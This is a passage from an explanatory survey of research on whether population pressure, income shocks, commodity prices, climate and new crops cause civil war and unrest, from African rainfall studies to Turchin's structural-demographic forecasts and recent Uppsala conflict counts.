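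The estimate also applies only to small departures from a country's own trend, and cannot hold for differences as large as that between a young country and an old one. Taken literally, it means 10 per cent more teenagers would add 23 percentage points to the chance of conflict. Ludwig's other results support the opportunity-cost explanation, because a large generation was less dangerous in years when rainfall was good and farm output was high.

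### Surplus men

There is less evidence that unmarried men cause wars, as Hudson and den Boer feared. In Urdal's study of 27 Indian states between 1956 and 2002, a youth bulge raised the risk of armed conflict, particularly in states where men far outnumbered women. But a surplus of men did not contribute to violent political events, a broader category than armed conflict. A youth bulge contributed to riots between Hindus and Muslims where cities were very unequal.

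Indian states with many surplus men may differ from the rest in other ways that affect violence, and Urdal had no outside influence, such as the African droughts, that he could use to separate these causes. He and Kristian Hoelscher also considered gender imbalance in a study of 55 large cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. They found that large numbers of young men were generally not associated with more unrest, violent or peaceful.

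### Bad harvests

If low earnings make people easier to recruit, conflict should become more likely when incomes fall. Researchers cannot simply compare incomes with conflict, because war also makes people poorer. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti got round this problem in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004) by using year-to-year changes in rainfall to predict economic growth in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. A fall of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by more than 12 percentage points, which is nearly half the average chance of 27 per cent. The effect was much the same in richer and poorer countries, and in more and less democratic ones.

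But rainfall predicted growth only weakly, which makes the estimate less reliable. An economic slump can lead to conflict by weakening the government as well as by making recruits cheaper, and Miguel and colleagues thought both effects were probably at work.

In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a comment on their article, Ciccone (2011) objected that they measured rainfall by its change from the previous year. If a place that normally gets 1,000 millimetres of rain a year gets 1,200 in one wet year, the return to normal counts as a 17 per cent fall, although nobody has suffered a drought. Ciccone found that the original result came from conflicts two years after unusually wet years, not from conflicts that followed dry ones. In newer data, up to 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and conflict.

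*Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel and Satyanath, 2011) replied that the estimate for economic growth changed little when the amount of rain was used instead of the change in rainfall. It also argued that people may react to becoming worse off, even if they are only returning to normal. After 1999 rainfall no longer predicted African growth, so in Miguel and Satyanath's view the newer data could not test the effect of income. The exchange leaves the rainfall evidence weaker than the original article suggested. Both sides recommended studying areas smaller than whole countries.

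### Coffee, oil and other prices

During its long civil war, Colombia exported both coffee, which takes many workers to produce, and oil, which takes few. Dube and Vargas explain in *Resource Curse in Reverse* that the world price of coffee fell by 73 per cent between 1998 and 2003 because Brazil and Vietnam were growing more of it. The war had not caused the fall, so the two economists could compare coffee districts with the rest of the country.

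Dube and Vargas found in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, first drafted in 2006, that wages fell and violence increased most in the districts that grew the most coffee. Oil had the opposite effect. When its price rose, violence increased in the oil region, where local governments had more money for armed groups to seize. This is difficult to explain if poverty leads to war mainly by weakening the state, because districts with larger budgets should then have become safer.

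Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, checked whether the pattern holds elsewhere. They found 46 studies that used changes in world prices as natural experiments, and put 88 estimates from 37 of them on a common scale. Across all commodities, higher prices had no effect on conflict on average, but different types of commodity had opposite effects. The table shows how many standard deviations conflict changed when prices rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something typically varies. It leaves out ten estimates that mixed several types of commodity.

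| Commodity | Number of estimates | Change in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 |
| Minerals that people dig by hand, such as some diamonds and gold | 16 | +0.004 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | none detected |

The numbers look tiny, but prices sometimes change a lot. Coffee prices rose by 190 per cent between 1993 and 1998, and Blair and colleagues calculate that a rise of that size would have reduced attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 per cent. Hand-dug diamonds provide many jobs but are easy to steal, and that temptation seems to outweigh the benefit of the jobs.

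The result for farm products varies from place to place. When the researchers allowed for this variation, the average effect shrank to −0.009, which they could not distinguish from zero. Some exceptions fit the theory. For example, higher banana prices made conflict worse only where the fruit was grown on large plantations, not on small farms, which used more labour.

Most of this evidence concerns smaller conflicts. *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) extended it to wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, using data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. A rise of one standard deviation in farm prices reduced the risk of a new civil war by about 30 per cent. Ciccone's support for the link between farm incomes and war is more notable because he had been the leading critic of the rainfall result.

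An earlier study had found no such effect in the same data, and Ciccone traced the difference to the price index. For example, if coffee costs 200, cotton costs 50, and each makes up half of a country's exports, a geometric price index that weights them equally stands at 100. If unrest in the coffee region then cuts coffee to a quarter of exports, an index that updates its weights falls to about 71, although neither price has changed. Ciccone kept the weights fixed, so his index moved only when world prices did.

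### Unemployment and insurgency

Governments that fight insurgents often pay for job schemes in the belief that men with work will not join. Berman, Callen and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Do working men rebel?* by comparing unemployment surveys with records of violence in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines. Attacks on the government and its allies were less common where more people were out of work, which is the opposite of what those governments would expect. Attacks that killed civilians had no significant relation to unemployment.

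Lower violence where unemployment is higher does not show that unemployment brings peace. Checkpoints and roadblocks may stop attacks and also keep people from getting to work. Poverty may make it cheaper for the government to buy information about insurgents, and a busier economy may give insurgents more businesses to extort. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2012), the researchers cautioned that unemployed men may still be drawn to insurgency, but that stronger forces hide the effect.

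An insurgency may also need so few men that the supply of recruits does not limit it. In a hypothetical province with 500,000 men of fighting age and 10 per cent unemployment, 50,000 men are out of work. If an armed group needs 1,000 men and a job scheme halves unemployment, the group still has 25 unemployed men for every place. Unemployment should therefore matter more to a large peasant army than to a small group that plants bombs.

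### Job programmes as tests

A trial can show more directly how work affects recruitment. Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan ran one in Liberia with 1,123 men, most of them former fighters, who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. They randomly offered some of them a place on a programme that provided farm training, counselling, tools and supplies. Fourteen months after the programme ended, men who had taken part earned about 12 dollars more a month and spent about a fifth fewer hours on illegal work.

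During the trial, war broke out in neighbouring Ivory Coast, and recruiters looked for Liberian mercenaries. Men who had taken part in the programme reported about a quarter less involvement with the recruiters. The effect was largest among men who had not yet received all their supplies and expected a payment later. They would have lost that payment by leaving, whereas men who already had their tools could sell them and go. Training without tools or money seemed to do little. The war ended within months and very few of the men fought in it, so the trial mainly measured their willingness to fight.

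India's rural work guarantee provided a much larger test. It promised each rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year at the minimum wage. The government introduced it in three stages between 2006 and 2008, beginning with poorer districts. The economist Thiemo Fetzer compared the effect of poor monsoons on violence before and after the scheme reached each district. He found that poor monsoons had cut farm incomes and led to more insurgent violence before the scheme arrived, but that the link between monsoons and violence largely disappeared afterwards.

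Fetzer's result is consistent with that of Berman and colleagues because the Indian scheme gave people work when their other income failed, whereas Berman and colleagues compared unemployment across places that also differed in policing, trade and much else. Secure earnings seem to make some men harder to recruit, especially where rebels depend on poor farmers and labourers. They do not protect a boy whom rebels take by force, and a group with oil or diamond money may be able to pay more than a farm wage. Secure earnings also do not explain why leaders start a rebellion.

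Most of this evidence also concerns sudden changes, whereas Evenson's figures for India suggest that population growth lowers wages slowly. In a sudden slump, people give up less income by fighting that year, but what a victor could win in the long run hardly changes. Population growth also raises the value of land, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, and so increases what a victor could win. But slow growth gives people time to move away, change crops or have fewer children, so a poor harvest may bring recruits to a rebel army even if decades of slowly falling wages do not.

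## Whether population growth brought war before industry

Before industry, population pressure could build up over centuries, so the effects of slowly falling wages should be easier to see in that period than in a few decades of modern data. English labourers did earn less as their numbers grew, but researchers who compare many pre-industrial societies have not found that the more crowded ones fought more.

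*Population Dynamics and Internal Warfare* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2006) repeated an earlier test of this kind on a standard sample of societies described by anthropologists. The sample's scale for population density has seven steps, from under one person per five square miles to over 500 per square mile, and its scale for warfare has 17, from rare to almost constant. The correlation between the two was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Archaeologists had also noticed that wars in early Iran and Korea came when population was low or falling.

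### Why the correlation can vanish

Turchin and Korotayev nevertheless defended the idea that population growth leads to war. They argued that war also reduces population and that both effects take time, so population and war rise and fall in cycles that peak at different times.

The added example below follows two rules. The number of rebellions in each half-century is 3 less than the previous half-century's population in millions. The population in millions is 9 minus the number of rebellions in the previous half-century.

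| Years | Population (millions) | Rebellions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 6 | 1 |
| 51–100 | 8 | 3 |
| 101–150 | 6 | 5 |
| 151–200 | 4 | 3 |
| 201–250 | 6 | 1 |

Peace lets the population grow to 8 million, and the crowding brings five rebellions in the next half-century. These cut the population to 4 million, then peace returns and the cycle starts again. The population is 6 million in both the most peaceful and the most violent half-century, so the correlation between population and rebellions over a full cycle is exactly zero. Rebellions correlate perfectly with the population 50 years earlier.

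Ecologists know this pattern from predators and prey. In the Swiss Alps, the populations of a caterpillar that eats larch needles and the wasps that kill it rise and fall in cycles of eight or nine years, with the wasps two years behind. Within any one year, the two populations are only weakly and negatively correlated.

Turchin and Korotayev assumed that in societies without a state, fights start when foraging parties from different groups meet. Doubling the population roughly quadruples the number of these meetings. Fighting dies down slowly because each killing gives people a reason for revenge.

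For farming empires, they added a state treasury to the model. Suppose an empire's land can feed at most 100 million people. The tax each person can pay shrinks as land runs short, from 0.7 coins at 30 million people to 0.2 at 80 million, while soldiers, officials and roads always cost 0.4 coins per person.

| Population (millions) | Revenue (million coins) | Spending (million coins) | Balance (million coins) |
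|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 12 | +9 |
| 60 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 80 | 16 | 32 | −16 |

The population keeps growing past 60 million because people still have enough to eat. The government spends its reserves until it cannot pay the army, and civil war breaks out. War kills people and confines farming to land near fortified places, so the empire can feed fewer people. Once the population has fallen far enough, a government can collect a surplus again.

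### England, China and Rome

A correlation of zero fits this theory, but it also fits the simpler view that population has no effect on war. Turchin and Korotayev needed records of population and war over several centuries to distinguish between the two explanations.

England has the best data. Between 1450 and 1800, its population stagnated or fell during the Wars of the Roses and the upheavals of the seventeenth century, and grew fast in the calmer sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. A model that predicted population and unrest from their values 30 years earlier accounted for 85 to 93 per cent of the variation.

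China's population rose from 12 to 60 million under the Western Han dynasty. The state then collapsed amid a great peasant uprising, and a census in AD 57 found only 21 million people. A second cycle under the Eastern Han ended even worse. Across both cycles, population explained only 9 per cent of the variation in the level of internal war, with a slightly negative relation, but 72 per cent of the variation in how fast internal war was rising or falling. Results for Tang China were similar. Those for the Roman Empire were weaker because its population is so uncertain.

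These percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. England's 350 years and the five centuries of Han data each contain only about two cycles. The researchers also smoothed the records of unrest, which makes neighbouring years look alike. They answered this objection by fitting the model to one half of each record and predicting the other, mostly with success, but the number of cycles is still small. A census taken after a civil war also misses people officials can no longer reach, which exaggerates the fall in population.

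The theory applies only to war within a society. Turchin and Korotayev left out wars of conquest because most empires fought them almost continuously, whatever was happening to their population. Fairly small professional armies did the fighting, usually on the frontiers, so these wars seldom reduced the population of the heartland. Foreign war could also postpone civil war. During the Hundred Years War, many English nobles without good prospects at home went to fight in France. The Wars of the Roses began soon after the French drove them out.

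### Rival elites and the forecast of 2010

Ambitious nobles are central to structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone developed to explain why states broke down in early modern England, France, Turkey and China. Turchin later turned it into a mathematical model. When population growth lowers wages, landowners and employers get richer and more families want high office, but the number of posts hardly grows. Some of those who miss out lead the discontented poor against a government running short of money.

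Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, describe an index of this pressure, which multiplies three measures:

- Popular distress is GDP per head divided by the wage, times the share of people who live in cities, times the share aged 20 to 29.
- Rivalry within the elite is GDP per head divided by the average elite income, times the number of elite members per government job.
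- The weakness of the state is public debt as a share of GDP, times the share of people who distrust the government.

If each measure rises by a quarter, the index nearly doubles. But a solvent, trusted government can keep it low even while wages fall.

In February 2010 Turchin used the theory to warn in the journal *Nature* that the coming decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe, where unrest had been declining for decades. Ten years later, he and Korotayev judged the forecast accurate. In data up to 2018, riots and anti-government demonstrations in the United States became roughly ten times as frequent after 2010, and Britain, France, Italy and Spain showed similar increases. But most of these events were peaceful. In the United States, demonstrations outnumbered riots five to one, whereas riots had dominated in the late 1960s.

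The most specific objection concerns the elite. Turchin's model calculated the number of elite members from wages instead of counting them, on the assumption that low pay for workers lets more people become rich. It also assumed that the elite share whatever workers do not receive. If the number of elite members doubles and that sum stays the same, each gets half as much and the measure of rivalry quadruples, but if each member's income also doubles, the measure does not change. *The structural-demographic theory revisited* (2023) put American census data on elite numbers and incomes into the index. The index then stayed flat instead of climbing steeply after 2010, because the elite's rising incomes outweighed its growing numbers.

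Something the index leaves out could also have caused the increase in protest. Protest increased similarly in France, Italy and Spain, for which the two researchers had no full model, so the cause may be something the countries shared, such as the financial crisis of 2008. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works in Turchin's field, which uses mathematical models to study history. They point out that one accurate forecast cannot validate a research programme, and that researchers have applied the theory more than they have tested it. Turchin wrote or co-wrote about a third of the works.

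Even a perfect forecast would do little to test Malthus's argument about population, because the American index rose partly from wages lagging behind GDP per head. That can happen in a country with plenty of land and slow population growth.

### Cold periods

Weather provides a clearer test than population because wars could not have caused it. In 2007 the Hong Kong geographer David Zhang and colleagues compared temperatures with the number of wars between 1400 and 1900, and found more wars in cold periods in both Europe and China. They argued that cooling reduced harvests and raised food prices, which led to war, famine and population decline. In this account a fall in the food supply causes the shortage, though a large population would have less food to spare.

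Five centuries contain only a few long cold periods, and the worst, in the seventeenth century, coincided with wars over religion and royal succession, which makes the effect of cold hard to isolate. Comparing places that cooled by different amounts at the same time partly solves this problem. *Winter is Coming* (Iyigun, Nunn and Qian, 2017) makes this comparison for Europe, North Africa and the Near East, and finds more conflict where the climate cooled, particularly in places that had already cooled during the previous fifty years. A later version, *The Long-Run Effects of Climate Change on Conflict* (Qian, Iyigun and Mueller, 2024), reports that an isolated change in temperature had little effect, apparently because farmers could cope with one bad spell but not with several in a row.

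### The potato

The spread of the potato allows a test of the opposite change, a lasting increase in food. The potato came from South America and yields far more calories per acre than wheat or barley. European farmers began to grow it widely around 1700. *The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400–1900* (Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) divides Europe, North Africa and the Near East into 274 squares, each 400 kilometres across, and counts the battles in each square for each of ten half-centuries, leaving out battles at sea and in colonial wars.

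They then compared squares whose soil and climate suit potatoes with squares where potatoes grow poorly, before and after 1700. If battles fell from four to three in a suitable square but rose from two to three in an unsuitable one, the estimated effect of the potato would be two fewer battles. This comparison removes the effects of fixed differences between places and of changes that affected all places equally, such as better guns.

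After 1700, a square one standard deviation more suitable for potatoes had 1.74 fewer battles per half-century than it otherwise would have. This effect is large relative to the average of 1.79 battles, but it is only 0.26 standard deviations because the number of battles varied so much between squares.

The estimate is less solid than it first appears, because much of it comes from two half-centuries before 1700, when suitable squares had unusually many battles compared with the others, and from 1801–1850, when they had unusually few. Measured against the early fifteenth century, a square with that much more suitability had about 3.1 extra battles in 1551–1600 and 1.7 extra in 1651–1700. In the four half-centuries after the potato arrived, it had 0.1, 0.4, 2.2 and 0.2 fewer. When the researchers left out one large war at a time, the effect was typically about 30 per cent smaller and sometimes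 no longer statistically significant.

Iyigun, Nunn and Qian (2017), in an earlier version with the same title, also found that the potato reduced battles in civil wars by 0.22 standard deviations, but battles in wars between states by only 0.08. Like the cycles in England and China, this suggests that pressure on food matters more for internal war. The potato also increased population, so Europe became more crowded and, if the estimate is right, more peaceful. That supports Malthus's own view that what matters is the number of people relative to their food, not how densely they live.

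In Asia, new crops had the opposite effect. In *The Columbian Exchange and conflict in Asia* (2020), Dincecco, Fenske and Menon studied 1,278 battles between 1000 and 1900 and found that conflict increased after 1500 where American crops could raise yields. For a typical area, the increase was about as large as the average level of conflict. Most of the effect came from South Asia, where several states competed for densely settled land.

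Both results are possible if people decide whether to fight by comparing the land they could win with the wages they would lose, as in the civil-war model of Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson. Iyigun and colleagues suggest that plentiful food in Europe raised real wages and made farmland less valuable. In South Asia, better harvests attracted more people and towns, which gave Indian rulers, and later the British, more reason to seize the land.

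### Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, is the most famous supposed case of a society that destroyed itself through overpopulation. Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) argues that the islanders cut down their forest, ruined the soil and turned to war and cannibalism. In its account, the population fell from perhaps 15,000 or more to a few thousand by the time Dutch sailors arrived in 1722.

The islanders' genomes do not fit a severe population collapse in the 1600s. Such a collapse would have left the survivors' descendants more closely related, sharing longer identical stretches of DNA. In 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues published the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. They used the genomes to estimate how the population had changed, and compared them with simulations of a severe collapse.

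In the same year, a satellite survey by Dylan Davis and colleagues found that the islanders' stone-covered gardens occupied far less land than earlier researchers had thought. The gardens could have helped support about 3,000 people, close to the number Europeans reported, so the island may never have had 15,000 inhabitants.

The islanders did lose their forest, and DNA cannot show whether they fought each other. But they seem to have adapted much as Boserup would have expected, by using stones to protect the soil and keep it moist. The documented catastrophe came in the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru carried off around 1,500 people and smallpox killed many of those who remained. By 1877 little more than a hundred were left.

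### Rarer but deadlier wars

Easter Island's farmers adapted without industry, but over the long run technology can change the reasons for war and how deadly it is. In *War and genocide*, Lagerlöf (2006) built a model in which adults divide their time between raising children and competing for food. When food is scarcer, they compete more and war becomes more likely. Better technology provides more food but also deadlier weapons.

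The table uses his formulas with numbers added for illustration. A person needs one unit of food to survive.

| Population | Food per person | Chance of war in a generation | Share killed if war comes | Average share killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 2 | 50 per cent | 5 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| 101 | 4 | 25 per cent | 14 per cent | 3.6 per cent |
| 501 | 20 | 5 per cent | 45 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

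In Lagerlöf's model, war becomes steadily less likely, but the average death toll rises before it falls. Luck also matters. During a long peace, population and technology grow together, and a society may become rich enough to stop fighting wars. If war breaks out before then, it kills more people than earlier wars did. Lagerlöf had in mind the long peace between Europe's great powers after 1871, which ended in the First World War.

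He assumed that scarcity causes war and that technology makes it deadlier, so his model cannot prove either. The second assumption is doubtful if we measure deadliness by the share of the population killed. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Is War Declining?*, Germany lost between a fifth and a third of its population in the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648, a larger share than in both world wars together. Military technology can also protect people.

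In *From Malthusian War to Solowian Peace* (2010), Lagerlöf gave a different reason for the decline of war. In the model, two countries can seize each other's land, but only farming needs land, so conquest becomes less attractive as industry grows. This fits the decline in wars between great powers during the nineteenth century. But if governments care more about farming than industry, the growth of industry can bring more war for a time.

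## Whether fast-growing populations have had more civil wars

Only a few pre-industrial states left records good enough to compare population with war, but researchers have figures for nearly every country since the Second World War. Simple correlations show little sign that countries with faster population growth had more civil wars, but two studies that tried to isolate the effect of population found that it was large.

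### Correlations across countries

One of the first large statistical studies, *Beyond Environmental Scarcity* (Hauge and Ellingsen, 1998), supported the neo-Malthusians. It compared all countries between 1980 and 1992 and found that deforestation, damaged soil and scarce fresh water raised the risk of armed conflict within a country, both alone and in combination with high population density. The effect was clearest for small conflicts. But a country's level of development and type of government predicted conflict better than any of these environmental problems.

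Ten years later, in *Blood and Soil?*, Theisen (2008) tried to reproduce earlier findings of this kind and failed with several of them. Only severe land degradation still raised the risk of civil conflict, and Theisen advised caution even about that. The links between civil conflict and poverty, political instability and dependence on fuel exports remained.

Urdal found that countries with fast-growing populations had no higher risk of a new armed conflict between 1950 and 2000. The risk was slightly higher where fast growth coincided with scarce land, and *Defusing the Population Bomb* breaks this result down by period. The combination clearly raised the risk in the 1970s, when the populations of poor regions were growing at close to their fastest and the superpowers were heavily involved in wars abroad. It had no detectable effect after the Cold War. The result for the 1970s also disappears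 if the sample excludes colonies and other dependencies.

The size of a population mattered much more than its growth. Kahl cites studies that found more internal wars in larger and denser countries, and Urdal also found more conflicts in larger countries. If his model uses the logarithm of population, as such models usually do, doubling a country's population raises the odds of a new conflict by about a fifth. Larger countries therefore have more conflicts, but fewer per inhabitant. For example, if a country of 10 million people has a 2 per cent chance of a new conflict each year, a country of 20 million would have a chance of about 2.4 per cent. The chance that at least one of two separate countries of 10 million had a new conflict would be nearly 4 per cent.

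Urdal's result for growth is weaker evidence against Malthus than it seems. He compared countries with similar infant mortality, his measure of development, so that poverty would not distort the result. But if population growth leads to war by making people poor, this comparison removes much of the effect. He also studied whether a conflict began in a given year, and a steady growth rate cannot explain why a war began late rather than early. A population that grows by 3 per cent a year more than triples in forty years, while its growth rate stays the same.

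Binningsbø, de Soysa and Gleditsch (2007), in *Green Giant or Straw Man?*, used a broader measure of pressure on resources, the ecological footprint, which is the estimated area of productive land and sea needed to supply what a country's people consume and absorb their waste. Between 1961 and 1999, countries with a larger footprint were substantially more likely to be at peace, the opposite of what neo-Malthusians would expect. But a large footprint usually reflects wealth, and a rich country that imports its food can have one without anybody going hungry. Countries whose own land and sea could supply more also tended to be more peaceful, which fits the neo-Malthusian view better, but this result was fragile.

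### The disease campaigns of the 1940s

War and bad government also affect population, so Acemoglu and colleagues studied the population growth that resulted from the disease campaigns of the 1940s instead of relying on simple correlations. Their main estimate was that roughly doubling a population led to about 4.2 more years of civil war in the 1980s than in the 1940s.

Their averages show where the estimate comes from. The table splits the countries in half by how much the campaigns should have reduced deaths. The population figures are calculated from the averages in their paper.

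| Expected fall in deaths | Population in 1980 compared with 1940 | Years of civil war in the 1940s | Years of civil war in the 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2.3 times | 0.98 | 2.09 |
| Small | 1.7 times | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Civil war increased by 1.1 years per country in the first group and fell by 0.2 in the second, a difference of 1.3 years. Population grew by about 40 per cent more in the first group than in the second. The average rise in the whole sample equals about two successive rises of 40 per cent, so doubling the difference gives a rough estimate of 2.6 extra years of war. The full estimate is higher because it uses each country's expected fall in deaths instead of dividing countries into two groups. Its margin of error runs from about 1.4 to 7 years.

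The estimate makes more sense as a comparison between countries. A country whose population grew by 10 per cent more than another's could expect about 0.6 more years of civil war in the 1980s. The 4.2 years cannot be what population growth added to the average country, because that country's time in civil war rose by only half a year, from 0.7 years in the 1940s to 1.2 years in the 1980s. Something else would have had to remove the other 3.7 years, but the average country had only 0.7 years of war to begin with.

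Acemoglu and colleagues also checked earlier trends and found that, between 1900 and 1940, neither population nor civil war had risen faster in the countries that would later benefit most from the campaigns. An older difference between these countries and the others is therefore less likely to explain the result, although the check on civil war covers only 36 countries.

They then looked at where the effect occurred. The table shows their results as extra years of conflict in the 1980s for the average rise in population. An asterisk marks figures they could not distinguish from zero.

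| Conflicts or countries | Extra years of conflict |
|---|---|
| Conflicts related to natural resources | 6.2 |
| Other conflicts | 0.6* |
| Densely populated countries | 6.3 |
| Thinly populated countries | 2.2* |
| Countries with slow economic growth | 4.2 |
| Countries with fast economic growth | 0.1* |
| Countries whose export prices fell often | 3.1 |
| Countries whose export prices fell less often | 1.1* |

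The last four rows divide up the total effect and show that almost all of it came from countries whose economies grew slowly, as the model predicts. But civil war also slows economic growth, so some countries may be in the slow group because they were at war. The export price results help with this problem because a civil war in one country rarely changes world prices.

The result for natural resources also supports the Malthusian explanation, but less firmly, because a conflict may be related to resources either because farmers are short of land or because rebels sell diamonds, and only the land shortage is scarcity.

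The effect depends on the period and the data. It was weaker up to 1970, perhaps because scarcity takes decades to build up. It was also about half as large when the researchers compared the 1940s with the 2000s instead of the 1980s. They attribute this later decline partly to the end of the Cold War, since population growth had led to more conflict in countries where the American and Soviet secret services had intervened more. With the Uppsala data for every decade from the 1940s to the 1980s, the estimate was also about half as large and no longer statistically significant. The researchers found no effect on wars with other countries.

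### Better health and missing African data

The main objection to this design is that the disease campaigns, besides increasing the population, also left adults healthier, changed the age structure and gave parents more reason to keep children in school. Healthier men are better able to fight, but they can also earn more, which should make them harder to recruit. Ignoring these changes could therefore make the effect of population look too large or too small.

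Acemoglu and colleagues added the share of people aged 15 to 34 to their calculations, and then the life expectancy of 20-year-olds. Neither had a significant effect on conflict. The estimated effect of population did not shrink, although it became much less precise when they included life expectancy. Schooling did not seem to explain the result either. The campaigns changed health and age structure at the same time as population, so the effects are hard to separate, and the researchers advise caution for this reason.

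The best-known causal estimate excludes most of sub-Saharan Africa for lack of death records, and this problem is harder to overcome. The results stayed similar when the researchers left out one continent at a time, so no single region in the sample produced them. But we can infer little from this about countries outside the sample. The gap matters especially because, according to DW, Africa had more conflicts involving a state in 2025 than any other continent, and it also has the fastest population growth.

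### Malaria and protest in Mexico

Acemoglu and colleagues repeated their test within Mexico, where laws and national politics were the same for everyone. Malaria caused 24 per cent of deaths in the state of Tabasco in 1940, but no more than 1 per cent in Mexico City, mainly because of differences in climate. In the 1940s and 1950s the government sprayed DDT across the country, and by 1970 hardly anybody died of malaria.

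The researchers compared about 2,400 Mexican municipalities by how well their temperatures suited the malaria parasite. Between 1940 and 1960, the population grew by about 12 per cent more in a municipality with average suitability than in one with none. Mexico had no civil war in this period, so they counted the violent protests reported in two independent national newspapers during the 1960s. They estimated that a 10 per cent larger population led to about 1.3 more violent protests per 100,000 people, compared with an average of 2.3.

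Part of this increase is automatic, because the researchers divided the number of protests by the 1940 population. If a town grew by 10 per cent and its people protested as often as before, the measure would also rise by 10 per cent. But that would add only about 0.2 protests, far fewer than 1.3.

About two-thirds of the extra protests concerned land, water, mining or farm products. The increase in other violent protests was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for differences such as schooling and distance from cities. Population growth also had a larger effect where drought had struck during the growing season, but not where it had struck at harvest time, when dry weather does not harm maize.

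The Mexican results make it less likely that differences between national governments explain the international pattern. They leave open whether better health affected violence other than through population growth, because the malaria campaign also seems to have changed age structure and schooling, although allowing for these hardly changed the estimate. Violent protests are also very different from civil wars. In the 1960s the ruling party kept power through fraud and repression, and most fast-growing municipalities had no organised rebels.

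### Drought in Africa

*Population Size and Civil Conflict Risk* (Brückner, 2010) covers sub-Saharan Africa, the region that Acemoglu and colleagues had to leave out. Using data on 37 countries from 1981 to 2004, Brückner found that a 5 per cent increase in population raised the risk of civil conflict by about 6 percentage points.

Brückner used severe drought as an instrumental variable for population, because in a severe drought some people die, others leave the country, and couples have fewer children. In a working paper of the same title, Brückner (2009) estimated that such a drought reduced a country's population by about 1.6 per cent and increased the number of its refugees abroad by more than 80 per cent. If a smaller population makes conflict less likely, conflict should become rarer after a severe drought as long as incomes stay the same, so he used ordinary changes in rainfall and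 in export prices to account for changes in income.

The working paper gives much larger effects than the published article. The table puts them on the same scale.

| Estimate | Effect of 1 per cent more people | Effect of 5 per cent more people |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, chance of being in conflict | 6.6 points | 33 points |
| Working paper, chance of a new conflict | 5.2 points | 26 points |
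| Working paper, chance of being in conflict, simpler model | 1.2 points | 6 points |
| Published article, risk of conflict | 1.2 points | 6 points |

The two larger figures come from a model that removes each country's trend and the effects of events that touched all countries in the same year, such as the end of the Cold War. The simpler model removes neither, and its result matches the published one. Researchers usually prefer to remove trends, but population grows so smoothly that the result then depends on small yearly changes, and most African countries hold a census only about once in ten years. An estimate that grows more than fivefold with a reasonable change of method is too imprecise for forecasting.

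Drought may also affect conflict directly, which would bias Brückner's figure. If hungry people are more willing to fight, drought raises the risk of conflict and offsets part of the effect of a smaller population, so the figure would be too low. If drought leaves armies without food or brings in foreign aid that calms a dispute, it reduces conflict for reasons unrelated to crowding, and the figure would be too high.

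Brückner found less conflict in drought years, so the second possibility is the greater worry. In the working paper's fuller model, a drought that reduces the population by 1.6 per cent makes a country about 11 percentage points less likely to be in conflict, if income stays the same. Such a small fall in population seems unlikely to have so large an effect by itself. His tests found no sign that drought affected conflict in other ways, but another test suggested that his instruments might be too weak to give reliable answers.

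The estimate cannot apply to a doubling of the population, which equals about 14 successive increases of 5 per cent. At 6 percentage points each, these would raise the risk of conflict by about 85 points. The average African country had about a 27 per cent chance of being in conflict in the 1980s and 1990s, so its risk would rise to an impossible 112 per cent. The working paper's largest figure would add more than 450 points. Yet many African populations nearly doubled during the years Brückner studied, and most of those countries were not permanently at war.

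For comparison, the 4.2 extra years per decade that Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to roughly a doubling of population equal a 42-percentage-point increase in the chance of war in any one year. The two studies also disagree about which conflicts are affected. Acemoglu and colleagues found the effect in wars with at least 1,000 deaths, but Brückner found no significant effect on conflicts that killed 1,000 people in a year. He points out that this threshold excludes many conflicts in small countries. Sierra Leone was in civil conflict for more than 41 per cent of the years he studied, but reached 1,000 deaths in only 8 per cent.

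Brückner's results also do not fit Malthus's explanation very well. Because he held income per head constant, his estimate leaves out any effect that population has by making people poorer. The estimated effect was larger in ethnically divided countries and close to zero in countries with federal governments, and it was clear for conflicts over independence or self-rule. He suggests that more groups may want to govern themselves in a larger country, and this can happen without any shortage of land or food.

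### Recent conflicts and peaceful countries

World population growth has slowed from about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s to less than 1 per cent now, but conflicts have not become rarer. Uppsala University recorded more conflicts involving a state in 2025 than in any other year since 1946, and more wars than in any year since 1992. This is evidence against the growth rate being the main cause of war. The table compares Uppsala's latest figures with those of Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025) for the two previous years. The number of conflicts within states is the total minus the number between states.

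| Year | All conflicts involving a state | Between states | Within states | Wars of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 59 | 2 | 57 | 9 |
| 2024 | 61 | 4 | 57 | 11 |
| 2025 | 65 | 8 | 57 | 13 |

Conflicts between states account for the whole increase since 2023, while the number within states has remained high but unchanged. According to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026), the Uppsala researchers attribute part of the rise over the past decade to the weakening of the international order that the United States built after 1945. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, reports that the 65 conflicts of 2025 took place in only 35 countries. A government's fights against separatists in two regions count as two conflicts, so the total can rise without war spreading to new countries.

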